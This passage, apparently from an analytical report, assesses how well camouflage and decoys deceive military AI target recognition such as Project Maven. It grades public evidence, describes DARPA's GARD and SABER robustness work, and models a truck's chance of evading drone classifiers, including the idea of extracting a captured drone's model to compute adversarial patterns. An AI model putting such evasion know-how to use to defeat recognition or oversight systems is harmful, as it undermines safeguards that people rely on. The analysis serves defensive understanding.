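Measuring the effect of a deception requires knowing how often the software fails without it. The most complete public record covers Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply recognition software to drone video and later to satellite images. However, the published figures for Maven measure different things.

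| Period | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| First use, from late 2017 | More than half of detections were wrong | False alarms |
| Reported in 2024 | About 60% correct, against 84% for human analysts | Correct identification |
| First day of the 2026 war with Iran | Helped to strike more than 1,000 targets | Speed |

*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, gives the first figure. Manson reported the second for Bloomberg, from tests with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The system had been trained mainly on desert scenes and did worse elsewhere. The two figures cannot be compared to measure progress, because one counts false alarms and the other counts correct identifications.

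Figures for 2026 are available for speed but not for accuracy. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that performance has by all accounts improved dramatically, and that people still review the software's labels. In 2024 Maven already drew on 179 data sources in the Middle East, so a vehicle whose disguise works on one camera may still be detected through another source. But at a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, there is little time to examine each target unless many people share the work. One officer told Manson that he accepted the software's results in quick succession.

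Shabibi adds that the number of US strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate how often Maven's errors led to wrong strikes, whether or not anyone tried to deceive it.

If the 60% figure still held, four in ten tanks would not be correctly identified even without camouflage. A crew whose painted tank went unnoticed could easily credit the paint when the system would have missed the tank anyway.

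Maven's users have also used recognition software on a decoy. In late 2020, in the first of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers and Marines ran an algorithm on commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank in the open, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The result suggests that an inflatable can pass for a tank in a satellite image, where each pixel covers far more ground than in a drone's picture. The exercise did not test deception, however, because the organisers wanted the decoy to be found.

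### How strong each case is

| Case | Intended effect | Strongest public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks, 2026 | Hiding | Photographs and expert opinion | Weak: shows an attempt |
| Truck repainted as a dump truck, 2026 | Class change | One sighting | Weak: shows an attempt |
| Tyres on bombers, since 2023 | Hiding | A US official's general remark about computer vision | Weak to moderate: models reportedly failed |
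| Marines approaching a sensor | Hiding | A second-hand account of eight attempts | Moderate: a system reportedly failed |
| Inflatable tank, 2020 | None: a practice target | A report of an exercise | Moderate for detection, none for deception |

The table contains no recorded case of a weapon sparing a real target because of the deception. Only the dump truck was meant to look civilian, and there is no public information about how any software labelled it.

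### American research on deceiving and defending models

In 2019, DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop defences that work against many kinds of attack, including those the designers had not foreseen. Its public results are mainly tools for other researchers. They include Armory, software for testing a model's defences under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in ordinary surroundings. These tools help engineers compare defences, but they do not measure how well any weapon resists deception.

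SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) followed in 2025 and addresses that question more directly. DARPA wants the program to produce a team of specialists who attack the military's own AI systems before an enemy does. The targets are ground vehicles and aircraft that the forces expect to use within a few years, and the methods include physical patches, corrupted training data, and electronic and cyber attacks. An enemy could learn from detailed results which attacks work, so the most useful results are unlikely to become public.

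DSIAC, one of the Pentagon's research information centres, lists a request for techniques to defeat an adversary's AI target recognition.

### What a deceiver has to guess

To predict whether stripes will protect a truck, its crew would have to know which model an enemy drone uses, which sensors it carries, what threshold its makers set, when they last updated the model and what the drone's human operator does. The enemy keeps most of this secret, and some of it differs between drones.

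Suppose the crew estimates the chance that each of these works in its favour, given that those above it in the table already have.

| What the crew must guess | What has to be true | Invented chance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The stripes lower its score for the truck | 60% |
| Sensors | No heat camera gives the truck away | 50% |
| Threshold | The lowered score falls below it | 70% |
| Update date | The model has not yet learned the stripes | 80% |
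| Human role | No operator notices the truck | 40% |

The truck escapes only if all five conditions are true, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 6.7%. The truck will probably be found, even though four of the five conditions each have at least a 50% chance of being true. If the drone hunted without an operator, the last condition would no longer apply and the truck's chance of escape would rise to 16.8%.

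If a second drone carries the same software and sensors as the first, the first four lines turn out the same way for both, and only the operators differ. The truck then has a 0.168 × 0.4², or 2.7%, chance of escaping both. If everything about the two drones were independent, the chance would be below 0.5%. A pattern that fools one drone is therefore more likely to fool the next when an army uses one model in all its drones.

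The update date is hard to guess because the crew does not know which of its tricks the enemy has already recorded. Maurin, the decoy maker, argued in October 2026 that a false signature may work at first, but a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise it. He also suggested that a decoy the software rejects might still take up an analyst's attention. He presents both effects as hypotheses and calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

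The deceiver can replace some of the guesses with knowledge by recovering a crashed drone. If Russian engineers extracted the Hornet's model and its threshold, they could compute a pattern instead of choosing stripes by eye. Raising the chances for the model and the threshold to 95% each would increase the total from 6.7% to 14.4%, but the heat camera and the operator would still find most of the trucks.
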